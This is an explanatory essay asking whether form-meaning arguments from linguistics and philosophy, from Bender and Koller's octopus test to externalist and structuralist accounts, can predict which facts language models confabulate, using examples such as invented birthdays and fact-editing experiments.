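# Do form-meaning arguments from linguistics predict where language models confabulate?

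## What is confabulation, and what is the difference between form and meaning?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models and answer questions on almost any subject. Some of their answers are false, and the wording usually gives the reader no hint of it. One explanation, from linguistics and philosophy, is that text contains only the form of language, the marks on the page, so a system that learns from text alone never learns what the marks mean. Bender and Koller (2020) gave a well-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU*, but they were writing about whether models understand language and did not offer a theory of factual mistakes. Others have used the argument to explain such mistakes. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), for example, attributes false statements to the way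 models represent language, as relations among words with nothing in them that could be true or false. If an explanation of this kind is right, it should help predict which facts models get wrong, but it is much less clear that it does.

### What a language model learns to do

Training begins with a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After enough repetitions, a model that receives "The capital of France is" puts nearly all its probability on "Paris". To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text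 and repeats the process. Developers call this stage of training pretraining, and a model that has been through only this stage is a base model. The procedure never checks whether a sentence is true, and the model gives "Paris" a high probability because that is how the sentence usually continues.

A base model continues documents well but is awkward to talk to, so developers train it further. In one common method, people choose which of two replies they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. In another, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems or code, and training reinforces the successful attempts. Many models also learn from images paired with text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which training on preferences reduced false statements, including conspiracy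 theories and common misconceptions.

This later training complicates the argument about text, because a human judgement, a passing test and a photograph each add something that text prediction alone lacks. Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained to predict strings of text. Their definition covers a base model that has seen only text but mostly excludes a finished chatbot.

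### Confabulation and similar errors

A confabulation is a specific, plausible and false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles with three different years, all of them wrong.

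Some errors look similar but have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. There is one D, and the question contains all the evidence needed to count it. An error that contradicts the prompt, such as this miscount or a summary that misreports a pasted article, does not show that the model lacks a fact about the world.

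Other falsehoods come straight from the training text. According to *Language Without Propositions*, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in large text collections considerably more often than the correction does, and collections from before 2020 usually call Pluto the ninth planet far more often than a dwarf planet. A model that repeats the myth has accurately learned an error in its training text. *Language Without Propositions* reserves the word "confabulation" for claims that do not occur in the training text. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because copied and invented falsehoods look the same in a model's output and most developers do not publish their training text.

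Abstention is a reply in which the model says it does not know instead of guessing, which leaves the user without an answer but not with a false belief. Researchers have often failed to distinguish abstention from confabulation. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work did so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include replies in which the model said it did not know.

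"Hallucination" is still the usual word, but some authors want to replace it, and Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) collect their reasons in *Confabulation*. To hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, and it is odd to say that a text predictor perceives anything. In psychiatry, confabulation means producing a false memory with no intention to deceive, which is closer to what a language model does. Healthy people also confabulate when they fill gaps in a story. The word is also more considerate toward people with mental illness, though Sui and colleagues concede that both terms still compare a program with a patient.

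Even those who use the term "confabulation" define it differently. Kim and colleagues reserve it for a confident error that persists through every rewording and change of settings they try. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Both kinds fit the broader definition.

### Why the measure matters

How abstentions are scored can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose models A and B are given the same 100 factual questions. Model A answers 40 correctly and 50 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Model B answers 30 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 60.

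| Measure | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (correct answers per question) | 40/100 = 40% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Wrong answers per question | 50/100 = 50% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 50/60 ≈ 83% | 10/70 ≈ 14% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but makes five times as many false statements. Most tests report accuracy, which gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess. The last row shows how often each model states a falsehood when it does not produce the right answer. A does so five times out of six, and B one time in seven. This measure can also mislead, because a model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other 5 falsely scores 100% on it, which is worse than A.

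The same care applies when comparing kinds of fact. If a model does badly on questions about how things feel to the touch, low accuracy alone does not show that it confabulates about them, because it may be abstaining.

### Form, meaning and reference

The form of the sentence "The river is frozen" is its observable part, such as letters on a page, sounds in the air, or bytes in a file. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and they distinguish two kinds. The conventional meaning stays constant across all occasions of use. Here, it is that a river, identified from context, has turned to ice. The intended meaning is what a speaker wants to convey on one occasion. A parent who says the sentence to a child with skates may mean "you can go out now", and a ferry operator may mean "no crossing today".

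In their notation, intended meaning is a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent it can evoke. Conventional meaning is a set *C* of pairs (*e*, *s*), where *s* is the expression's standing meaning in a language such as English. They define understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. A listener works out *s* from the words, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess *i*.

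Reference is the narrower relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. In the example, "the river" might refer to the stretch of the Danube outside the speaker's window. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) follows a long tradition that separates the symbol from both the concept and the object, so the word "heart", the concept of a heart and the organ that pumps blood are three different things. The truth of a sentence depends on the object, so nobody can find out whether the river is frozen by studying the word "river".

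A sentence's meaning is distinct from its truth, however. A speaker can understand the sentence and still be wrong about the ice, or lie about it, and Bender and Koller warn against confusing what someone intends to convey with the facts. So even if language models confabulate because they do not grasp meaning, that failure does not by itself determine which errors they will make.

### Meaning as a matter of other words

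Some theories of meaning do not start from the link between words and things. In *Course in General Linguistics*, compiled from lecture notes by students and colleagues after his death, the Swiss linguist Saussure (1916) describes the sign as a union of two mental items, the imprint of a sound (the signifier) and a concept (the signified). An actual tree is not part of the sign for "tree". The bond between signifier and signified is arbitrary, since nothing about an ox makes the French *bœuf* a better name for it than the German *Ochs*. Each sign also has a value, which depends on related signs in the same language. French *mouton* covers both the animal and the meat, but English has "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" has a different value from *mouton* even when both words refer to the same animal. Saussure compared words with coins. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, one must know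 what it buys, such as bread, and how it compares with other coins. Structuralism, the view associated with Saussure that a sign's meaning is its place among other signs, puts much more emphasis on the second kind of relation.

The American linguist Zellig Harris worked out how to study such relations from records of actual language. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) describes how Harris compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer" in 1954. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. This alone is enough to infer that an oculist is an eye doctor and not a lawyer. The distributional hypothesis generalizes this idea: words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how later software applied it. An influential program from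 2013 learned from text to represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result closest to the numbers for "queen". Language models go further and represent each word differently depending on the sentence around it. Harris also saw that shared contexts do not guarantee shared meanings, since "bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or meeting someone from Warsaw. The hypothesis also covers only how similar words are to one another, not what any of them refers to.

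The tradition takes its slogan from Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". He was discussing the word "ass", which habitually appears in English with phrases such as "you silly" and "don't be such an". Similarly, "cows" goes with "milk" and "tigresses" does not. But Firth treated the company of other words as one layer of meaning among several. A full description also had to cover the "context of situation", which includes the people present, what they do and say, the objects around them and the effect of the words. A text file preserves very little of this, so Firth's theory gives little support to the idea that text is enough. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that Harris and Firth held two quite different theories, although textbooks cite them together.

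### The learner with only a dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols. He gives the example of learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters to look up, never to anything the learner understands. Harnad thought this was difficult but possible for an adult who already speaks another language. Scholars have deciphered dead languages in something like this way, by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary, who would have neither.

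The learner lacks grounding, a link between words and the world through perception, action or feedback rather than through other words. Harnad proposed that a basic stock of words gets its meaning from the ability to recognise things by their sensory features, so someone who can reliably tell horses from donkeys on sight has grounded "horse". Other words can then be defined using that stock. A learner who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from words alone. Even on this account, most words do not need to be grounded directly, which makes it harder to say which facts a system without grounding should be unable to learn.

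Harnad was criticising a theory of the mind as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, not language models. He saw neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, as a promising way to connect words with sensory input. Others, including Bender and Koller, later applied the problem to networks that learn from text. Bender and Koller's own thought experiment features an octopus that taps a telegraph cable.

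### Predicting that models err, and predicting where

The claim that a text-only system will sometimes confabulate because it lacks meaning is weak. In the example of 100 questions, it fits any 50 wrong answers that model A might give, and so do many theories that have nothing to do with meaning. A claim about where the errors fall has to name the kinds of question in advance and can turn out to be wrong. For instance, someone might predict that a model will confabulate more about textures and smells than about birthdays.

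Kalai and colleagues make a prediction of this riskier sort without using the concept of meaning. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to confabulate on at least 20% of birthdays. Anyone with access to the text and the model can test this by counting those birthdays and measuring how often the model confabulates. To compete as an explanation of confabulation, a form-meaning argument must also predict which questions a model will get wrong before anyone has seen the answers.

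## Why might text alone be unable to teach meaning?

Bender and Koller make a claim about data: no learner could get meaning out of text alone, however clever the learner and however long the text. They do not number their premises, but the argument has roughly four steps:

1. A language model learns from form alone.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn that relation.
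4. Therefore a language model does not learn meaning.

The first step is true by Bender and Koller's definition of "language model". The second rests on the relations *M* ⊆ *E* × *I* and *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, where *E*, *I* and *S* are the sets of all expressions, communicative intents and conventional meanings. *M* contains only the pairs in which the expression can evoke the intent. Bender and Koller require a conventional meaning to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world, so *C*, like *M*, relates expressions to something outside language.

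*M* is like a table with expressions in the left column and intents in the right. A collection of text contains only the left column. The argument depends on step 3, the claim that nobody could work out the right column from the left. This claim is not obvious, because people choose their words to suit what they want to convey, which means the right column affects what appears in the left. Bender and Koller accept that intents shape text, which they describe as a projection of people's intents into form, but they think the projection cannot be reversed. They support this with thought experiments and research on how children learn to talk.

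The research on children is the weaker support. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Television pairs speech with pictures, so the children who watched it had more than form and still did not learn. These studies are decent evidence that children need interaction, but we can learn little from them about how much information a very large body of text contains.

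### The octopus, the Java code and the photographs

In the main thought experiment, A and B are English speakers stranded on separate islands who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

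At first A and O exchange small talk, and O gets by because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build anything. But it notices that A's message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks. O cannot give useful advice, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

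Two smaller cases require no creativity, only the ability to connect words to things. In the first, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. It must then execute a program and give the output. In the second, a model learns from English text and, separately, from many photographs that nothing connects to the text. It must then say how many of the dogs in a new photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and unfair, and say that this is their point. The tests are impossible because the training data lacks the information needed to pass them.

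All these tests require something other than a factual statement. A wants help with a catapult or a weapon, and the other two cases require a program's output and a look at a picture. Most factual questions are more like "When was Malala Yousafzai born?", which Bender and Koller give as an example of a question about the real world. The answer is a string of words that appears in many texts, so a system could produce it without being able to pick Yousafzai out of a crowd. The thought experiments are therefore mainly about connecting words to things, while a model can answer a factual question by connecting words to other words.

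### What Bender and Koller concede

Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning if its data contains more than form, such as photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or pairs of sentences in which people have labelled one as following from the other. They also discuss the objection that a model could learn Java's meaning from the code on GitHub, because that code includes unit tests. These are short programs that specify what output another program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agree that a model could learn some of Java's meaning from the tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they count this as partial grounding.

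That last condition seems too strict. A test requiring that 3 plus 5 give 8 is text, and a model that predicts text has to predict the 8. The model doesn't need labels showing which lines are tests. So for code and arithmetic, the left column of the table contains some of what is in the right column.

The concessions put most present systems outside the argument, or at least outside its simple form. Captioned images supply the pairing missing from the photograph case, and training that runs a model's code supplies the outputs missing from the Java case. It is less clear how much meaning a model can get from people's preferences between replies. DeepSeek-V3, which made up three birthdays for Adam Kalai, is a finished chatbot that was trained further after pretraining, so anyone who cites Bender and Koller to explain those birthdays also has to show that the later training failed to supply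 what pretraining left out.

A second limit on the argument, and one that matters more for confabulation, is that it contains no theory of factual error. This follows from Bender and Koller's warning not to confuse intent with fact. A model that learned all of *M* could recover exactly what the writer of a flat-earth pamphlet wanted to convey, but it would still need some other way to determine that the writer was wrong. Bender and Koller do not explain how a human or a machine gets from understanding to truth. Even the octopus fails by giving an empty reply, "Cool idea, great job!", rather than by stating a falsehood.

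### Bears, sums and infinite lists

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2019. One reply was to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait there until the bear had gone, and then give her all the sticks. Another was to place the sticks overhead, so that A's heart would stop and she would feel no fear. In their view, GPT-2 had learned which words occur near "bear" and "sticks" but not what the prompt meant.

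Current chatbots answer questions like this easily, typically telling A to back away slowly, not to run, and to hold up the sticks to look bigger. The octopus test is also a weak version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) tested a later OpenAI model and reports the result in its title. Neither result refutes the argument. GPT-4 and its successors learned from images and human feedback as well as text, and advice about bears is common on the internet, so a model could repeat it without working anything out. A fair test would need a text-only model and an emergency that nobody has written about.

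Arithmetic is a better test because Bender and Koller made a definite claim about it. They asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten and five, along with one continuation that contained no answer. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", not just GPT-2. This is the closest the paper comes to predicting a particular kind of false statement, and the prediction failed. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points to work in which small transformers, networks of the type behind language models, learned to add integers. He thinks Bender and Koller overlooked what a preference for simple explanations can do. Astronomers could observe only the movements of the planets, not the mechanism behind them, and still arrived at a good theory by preferring simpler ones. Addition is an easy case, though, because it follows a few exact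 rules. The success with it does not carry over to facts such as a person's birthday, which follow no rule.

The mistake about arithmetic probably has the same source as a more general claim. Bender and Koller argue that O could not go on producing sensible replies forever without learning meaning, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. But a system that doesn't understand meaning can still do more than memorise. There are 10²⁰ ways to pair two numbers of up to ten digits, far too many to store, but the method of addition taught in schools needs only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) adds that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to predict the rest some other way. O can also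 do more than memorise, since in the story it groups words that occur in similar contexts and treats them as partly interchangeable.

Generalising does not guarantee correct answers. Confabulation, in the narrow sense of a false claim that appears nowhere in the training text, depends on generalising, because a system that only repeated stored sentences could reproduce other people's mistakes but not make new ones.

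It is also hard to say what success by a text-only model would count against the argument. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translation. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it could instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Søgaard discusses similar results, in which programs match the words of two languages from separate texts because the words form similar patterns in both. He takes this as evidence that models learn more than relations among words. Success at any other task could be interpreted in either way, so it is unlikely to settle the dispute.

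### Meaning as a role among concepts

Some critics reject step 2. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that many meaningful words have nothing to refer to. "Justice" picks out no object, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even "postage stamp" does not seem to get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house, people would still recognise them as stamps. A stamp is roughly something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this view, a word's meaning is its conceptual role, which is how its concept connects to others, such as payment, letter and delivery. Reference is part of that role for only some words.

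If this is right, text is a much better source of meaning than the octopus story suggests. People's concepts shaped the text, so a learner may be able to work back from the text to the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell whether a model has meanings from its training data, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They agree that the octopus doesn't know some things, such as what a coconut looks like, but compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew about H₂O.

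Bender and Koller had already declined to count such relations as meaning, because these relations leave out the use of language to convey intents. Part of the dispute is therefore about the word "meaning". Søgaard suspects that the two sides largely agree, and that those who say models have no semantics mean that models have learned relations among expressions but not reference.

Conceptual roles can also be full of errors. A medieval astronomer had a rich concept of the Sun, tied to day, heat and the seasons, but it included the false belief that the Sun circles the Earth. If a model has concepts in this sense, they may be just as mistaken, and the theory doesn't predict where the mistakes will be.

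### Do a model's words refer?

Another reply is that meaning does involve reference, but speakers can refer to things they have had no contact with. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might be produced. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace its letters. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends it as a text message after reading one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, although he never met the man and his only substantial belief about him is mistaken.

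The history of the name connects Luke to Peano, running from the article back through other speakers to Peano. This is the externalist view of reference, developed by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, and it also applies to words other than names. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet someone who calls an elm a beech has said something false, so that person's word "beech" still refers to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this view to models. The strings in the training text are more than shapes, because people used them to refer to things. If a model belongs to the community of people who use "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model does belong. Membership may require some minimal intention to use words as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can have one.

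Replies to the externalist argument mostly concern its scope. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, hold that it covers only a narrow class of expressions, namely names and words for natural kinds such as "water". It does not fit "democracy", which has no object at the start of its history, or "here", which depends on where the speaker is. They also doubt the underlying theory, since they think that people refer and words do not. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not in general ground its reference even for human speakers. By contrast, Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if it has no mental states, because they depend on an existing language.

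In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five kinds of grounding that they think the debate confuses. Words may connect to perception and action (sensorimotor grounding), to other words (relational), to what speakers share in conversation (communicative) or to a store of known facts (epistemic). Harnad's problem with the dictionary concerned the fifth kind, referential grounding, which makes an internal state represent a particular thing in the world.

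Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding, in which an internal state refers to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Further training for factual accuracy can meet the second because it preserves internal states that help a model give true answers. On this account, a model doesn't need images to refer, and images wouldn't be sufficient, since a model might learn only patterns among pixels. Søgaard objects that if a base model were already so good that further training changed nothing, the account would absurdly imply that the model refers after that training but not before.

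### The case that outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the sceptical side with a different argument from Bender and Koller's. They hold that a sentence has a meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and thinks she is talking about one. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false, so her intention must have settled the meaning. Borrowing a name also requires suitable intentions. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor.

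Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack such intentions is less convincing. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. That is true of the numbers a model starts with, but as Grindrod explains, a transformer is designed to replace them with numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that even these numbers have no meaning in themselves and can be interpreted in endless ways, but the same seems true of the firing of neurons.

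A community could have a language, English*, with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its members wrote the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would learn the same parameters and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. The model would have no way to determine from the text which language it was learning. This supports step 3 of Bender and Koller's argument, at least for reference.

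### Can a meaningless sentence be false?

If outputs mean nothing, they cannot be false. Ants that happen to trace a sentence about Peano in the sand are not wrong about him. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 would not have been wrong about Kalai's birthday, and it would not have confabulated, since a confabulation is a false statement. Anyone who says that models confabulate because their outputs are meaningless is therefore treating those outputs as meaningful.

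Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid the contradiction by letting the reader supply the meaning. They describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation". In their account, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the text, which produces what they call "ersatz meaning". Baggio and Murphy are uneasy about leaving so much to readers. Suppose a model writes a partly false biography of Peano. If "Peano" in the biography refers to nobody, then "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only because of how people choose to read it, and it becomes difficult to hold the text to any standard. Baggio and Murphy suggest saying that the biography is *about* Peano, as it would be if a person had written it, without claiming that the model can refer to him.

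The choice of a theory of meaning makes almost no difference to measuring confabulation. Someone who marks 100 answers reads them as ordinary English and checks them against the facts, whichever theory she prefers. The theories would lead to different marks only in odd cases. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If a name refers to whoever is the main source of its uses in the training text, "Muhammad" might refer to a famous boxer, and the customer's correct credit score would count as a mistake. They offer this as an objection to such theories, and no sensible marker would mark the answer wrong.

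A more serious difficulty with using meaninglessness to explain confabulation is that true outputs would be just as meaningless as false ones. If a model's correct answer "Paris" is as meaningless as its incorrect answer "3 July", the lack of meaning cannot explain why one is right and the other wrong. To account for the difference, a form-meaning argument has to identify something that varies from one fact to another.

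### Talking about someone you have never met

A model whose words did refer would not necessarily make fewer mistakes. Luke's word "Peano" refers, yet his statement is false. On an older theory of reference, "Peano" as Luke uses it would mean whoever fits his beliefs, which is the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. That person is Gödel, so Luke's statement would be true. It is false only because "Peano" refers to the real Peano, even though Luke's beliefs fit Gödel.

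If the article had correctly named Gödel, Luke's message would have been true, even though he would have had no closer connection to Gödel than he now has to Peano. Whether he tells the truth about people he has never met depends on how good his sources are and how well he remembers them. Mandelkern and Linzen accept the parallel for models, which "may be totally incompetent" about the facts of a subject and still refer to the things in it.

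A sentence can also keep its truth value when its words refer to different things. Suppose that in English* the name "Adam Kalai" refers to Kalai's front-door key, and "was born on" means "belongs to someone who was born on". In English*, "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" is about a key, but it is still false because Kalai was not born on 3 July. A text could therefore contain everything needed to get the date right without showing whether it is in English or English*.

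Only Coelho Mollo and Millière's account traces reference and accuracy to the same source, since on that account a model's internal states come to refer to things through training that rewards true answers. Such training may well reduce confabulation, but a philosopher who denied that the states refer to anything would expect the same reduction, because it would come from rewarding true answers.

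## How do structuralist accounts explain models' false statements?

Some writers go further than Bender and Koller and explain models' false statements directly from a theory of language. Most of them blame structuralism. They argue that models state falsehoods because developers built them on a theory of language that leaves out the world. Each account still has to explain why models get some facts right and others wrong.

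### From similar contexts to false sentences

Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, traces factual errors to the distributional hypothesis and explains how a program can use this hypothesis to represent words as numbers. Given the sentence "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs" and a window of two words on either side, the program pairs "fox" with "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over", then moves on to the next word. After processing a collection such as English Wikipedia, it compresses the pairs into a list of perhaps 200 numbers for each word. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. In one set of lists made with GloVe, a Stanford method, the nearest neighbours of "queen" include "princess", "lady", "Elizabeth" and "king".

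Alvarado argues that language models build on such lists and add no other kind of information about language, so the models can write a correct sonnet but cannot connect a word to a thing. Alvarado concludes that their false statements follow from this design. The essay reports no experiment and analyses no particular error. Its evidence is the general contrast between how well models write and how often they are wrong.

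Alvarado does not describe how similar contexts produce a particular false sentence, but the step is easy to fill in. "Paris" and "Madrid" occur in similar contexts, but replacing "Paris" with "Madrid" in "Paris is the capital of France" makes the sentence false. In a 2025 conversation quoted in Mácha's *Language Without Propositions*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly suggested that models blend things that tend to go together, even in cases where they never did. If so, a wrong answer should usually be of the right type, such as a wrong date in place of the correct one. DeepSeek-V3's three false birthdays for Adam Kalai fit this, but a person guessing his birthday would also give a date. The mechanism also fails to explain why the model got the birthday wrong, since models almost never get the capital of France wrong, even though "Paris" and "Madrid" are interchangeable in much the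 same way as "3 July" and "15 June".

Alvarado mistakenly writes that language models take the list of numbers that represents each word from a ready-made set such as GloVe. Some older language software did this, but in GPT-type models the numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with all the other parameters. GloVe would also be a poor fit because it covers whole words, whereas models work with tokens. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), who are as sceptical as Alvarado about grounding, mention random starting weights in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* as one reason the same text can produce different models.

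The mistake does not refute the argument, since lists learned during pretraining also come from text alone. But it weakens the inference from the limits of word lists to the limits of language models. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" produce almost the same word pairs, so a table of pairs barely distinguishes them. To predict the next sentence of the story, a model must distinguish them, and it has a large network beyond the word lists for doing so. Vromen (2024), in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, also treats an early word-list program as the key to understanding pretraining, but notes that later models represent sentences and larger structures too.

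### Are true answers accidents?

Alvarado also holds that models produce true sentences accidentally. People check claims by reasoning or by looking, and models have no such mechanisms, so their true outputs are at best unjustified true beliefs. Alvarado thus infers the status of all a model's true outputs from how the model learned. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "accidentally" means.

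It cannot mean "by chance". Language models answer nearly all questions about countries' capitals correctly, while someone drawing names from a hat would be right about once in 200 tries, since there are just under 200 countries.

Perhaps the structuralist claim is that truth is a by-product. Pretraining rewards good predictions, and Mácha calls factual accuracy an "unreliable by-product" of them. But some by-products are very reliable. Tree rings are a by-product of growth, yet in many climates counting them gives the tree's age, because the yearly cycle of seasons produces them. Many facts affect text in a similar way. For example, people write that Paris is the capital of France largely because it is. "By-product" is a fair description of accuracy in a base model, but its reliability has to be measured and will differ between facts. The description fits finished chatbots less well, because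 truth is part of the aim when they are trained on human feedback. Alvarado acknowledges that this feedback has made errors less frequent by discouraging untrue answers.

Alvarado's own emphasis is on justification. A model may be right without being able to show how it checked. *Computation and its Connotations*, a review on the blog Deontologistics, recalls the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex very reliably but cannot explain how. Because the workers are reliable, their thousands of correct answers are not accidental, even without an explanation. The review also distinguishes such workers from image-labelling programs and trained parrots, so reliability may not be enough for understanding.

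A more useful definition would count a true answer as accidental if the model would have given it even if the fact had been different. Suppose France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950. Writers would have recorded the move, and a model trained on their texts would now answer "Lyon". The answer "Paris" therefore depends on the fact, through the text. If Adam Kalai had been born on 15 June, one of DeepSeek-V3's three answers would have been true, but only by luck, since the model gave that answer even though his actual birthday is in autumn.

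On this definition, whether a true answer is accidental depends on how firmly the training text ties the answer to the fact. That tie is stronger for some facts than for others, and an explanation of confabulation needs a difference of this kind. But the difference is in the text about each fact, so a writer could appeal to it equally well without a theory of meaning. Kalai and colleagues do much the same when they describe confabulations as guesses that a model makes when it is uncertain. Alvarado does not draw the distinction in his essay, and predicts that models will make factual errors without saying which facts they should get wrong.

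### Sentences that can be true or false

Mácha agrees that models embody structuralism and attributes both their fluency and their failures to it, but thinks the debate about reference focuses on the wrong problem. Even if a developer grounded every word, a model could still combine those words into a false sentence. On this account, models represent tokens but not propositions, which are what sentences assert and can be true or false. For example, the proposition that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia is true, while the word "Windhoek" alone is neither true nor false.

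Mácha calls this the truth representation problem and distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that nothing in the training text or the user's prompt reliably marks which statements are true. The two are independent, since a model given only true statements might still store them badly, and a model that stored statements perfectly would be no use if they were all false. The myth that people use only 10% of their brains is an example of the source problem. Mácha attributes invented claims, such as a made-up birthday, to the representation problem because they do not appear in the training text.

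A simpler explanation for the birthday error is that the training text contains little or nothing about the date, so the model guesses. Storing facts in a different format would not supply a missing date, but it might make the gap detectable. A database with no entry for Kalai returns nothing, while a text predictor always has some probable next word. The strongest version of Mácha's claim may therefore be that models confabulate because they cannot detect such gaps. Judging that claim requires evidence about their internal states.

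The best evidence in the paper comes from attempts to edit facts inside models. De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, so that it answered "Windhoek". Afterwards, the model was less likely to give "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. Later experiments by other groups also found that a successful correction can distort related facts. Mácha's definition requires a stored proposition to have a truth value or a probability of being true, to be linked to a state of affairs or a reliable stand-in such as a curated database, and to be findable and changeable independently of other propositions. The editing results are a problem for the view that models store propositions in this sense, because they conflict with the last condition. But facts that can't be changed independently can still be accurate. The model was more likely to answer "Moscow" before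 the edit, when its facts were presumably just as interdependent.

Mácha proposes that future models give each basic proposition its own vector, or list of numbers, so that engineers could change one without affecting the others. The idea goes back to Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which describes a world of independent facts. No current commercial model works like this. Mácha considers better representation necessary but not sufficient for avoiding false statements.

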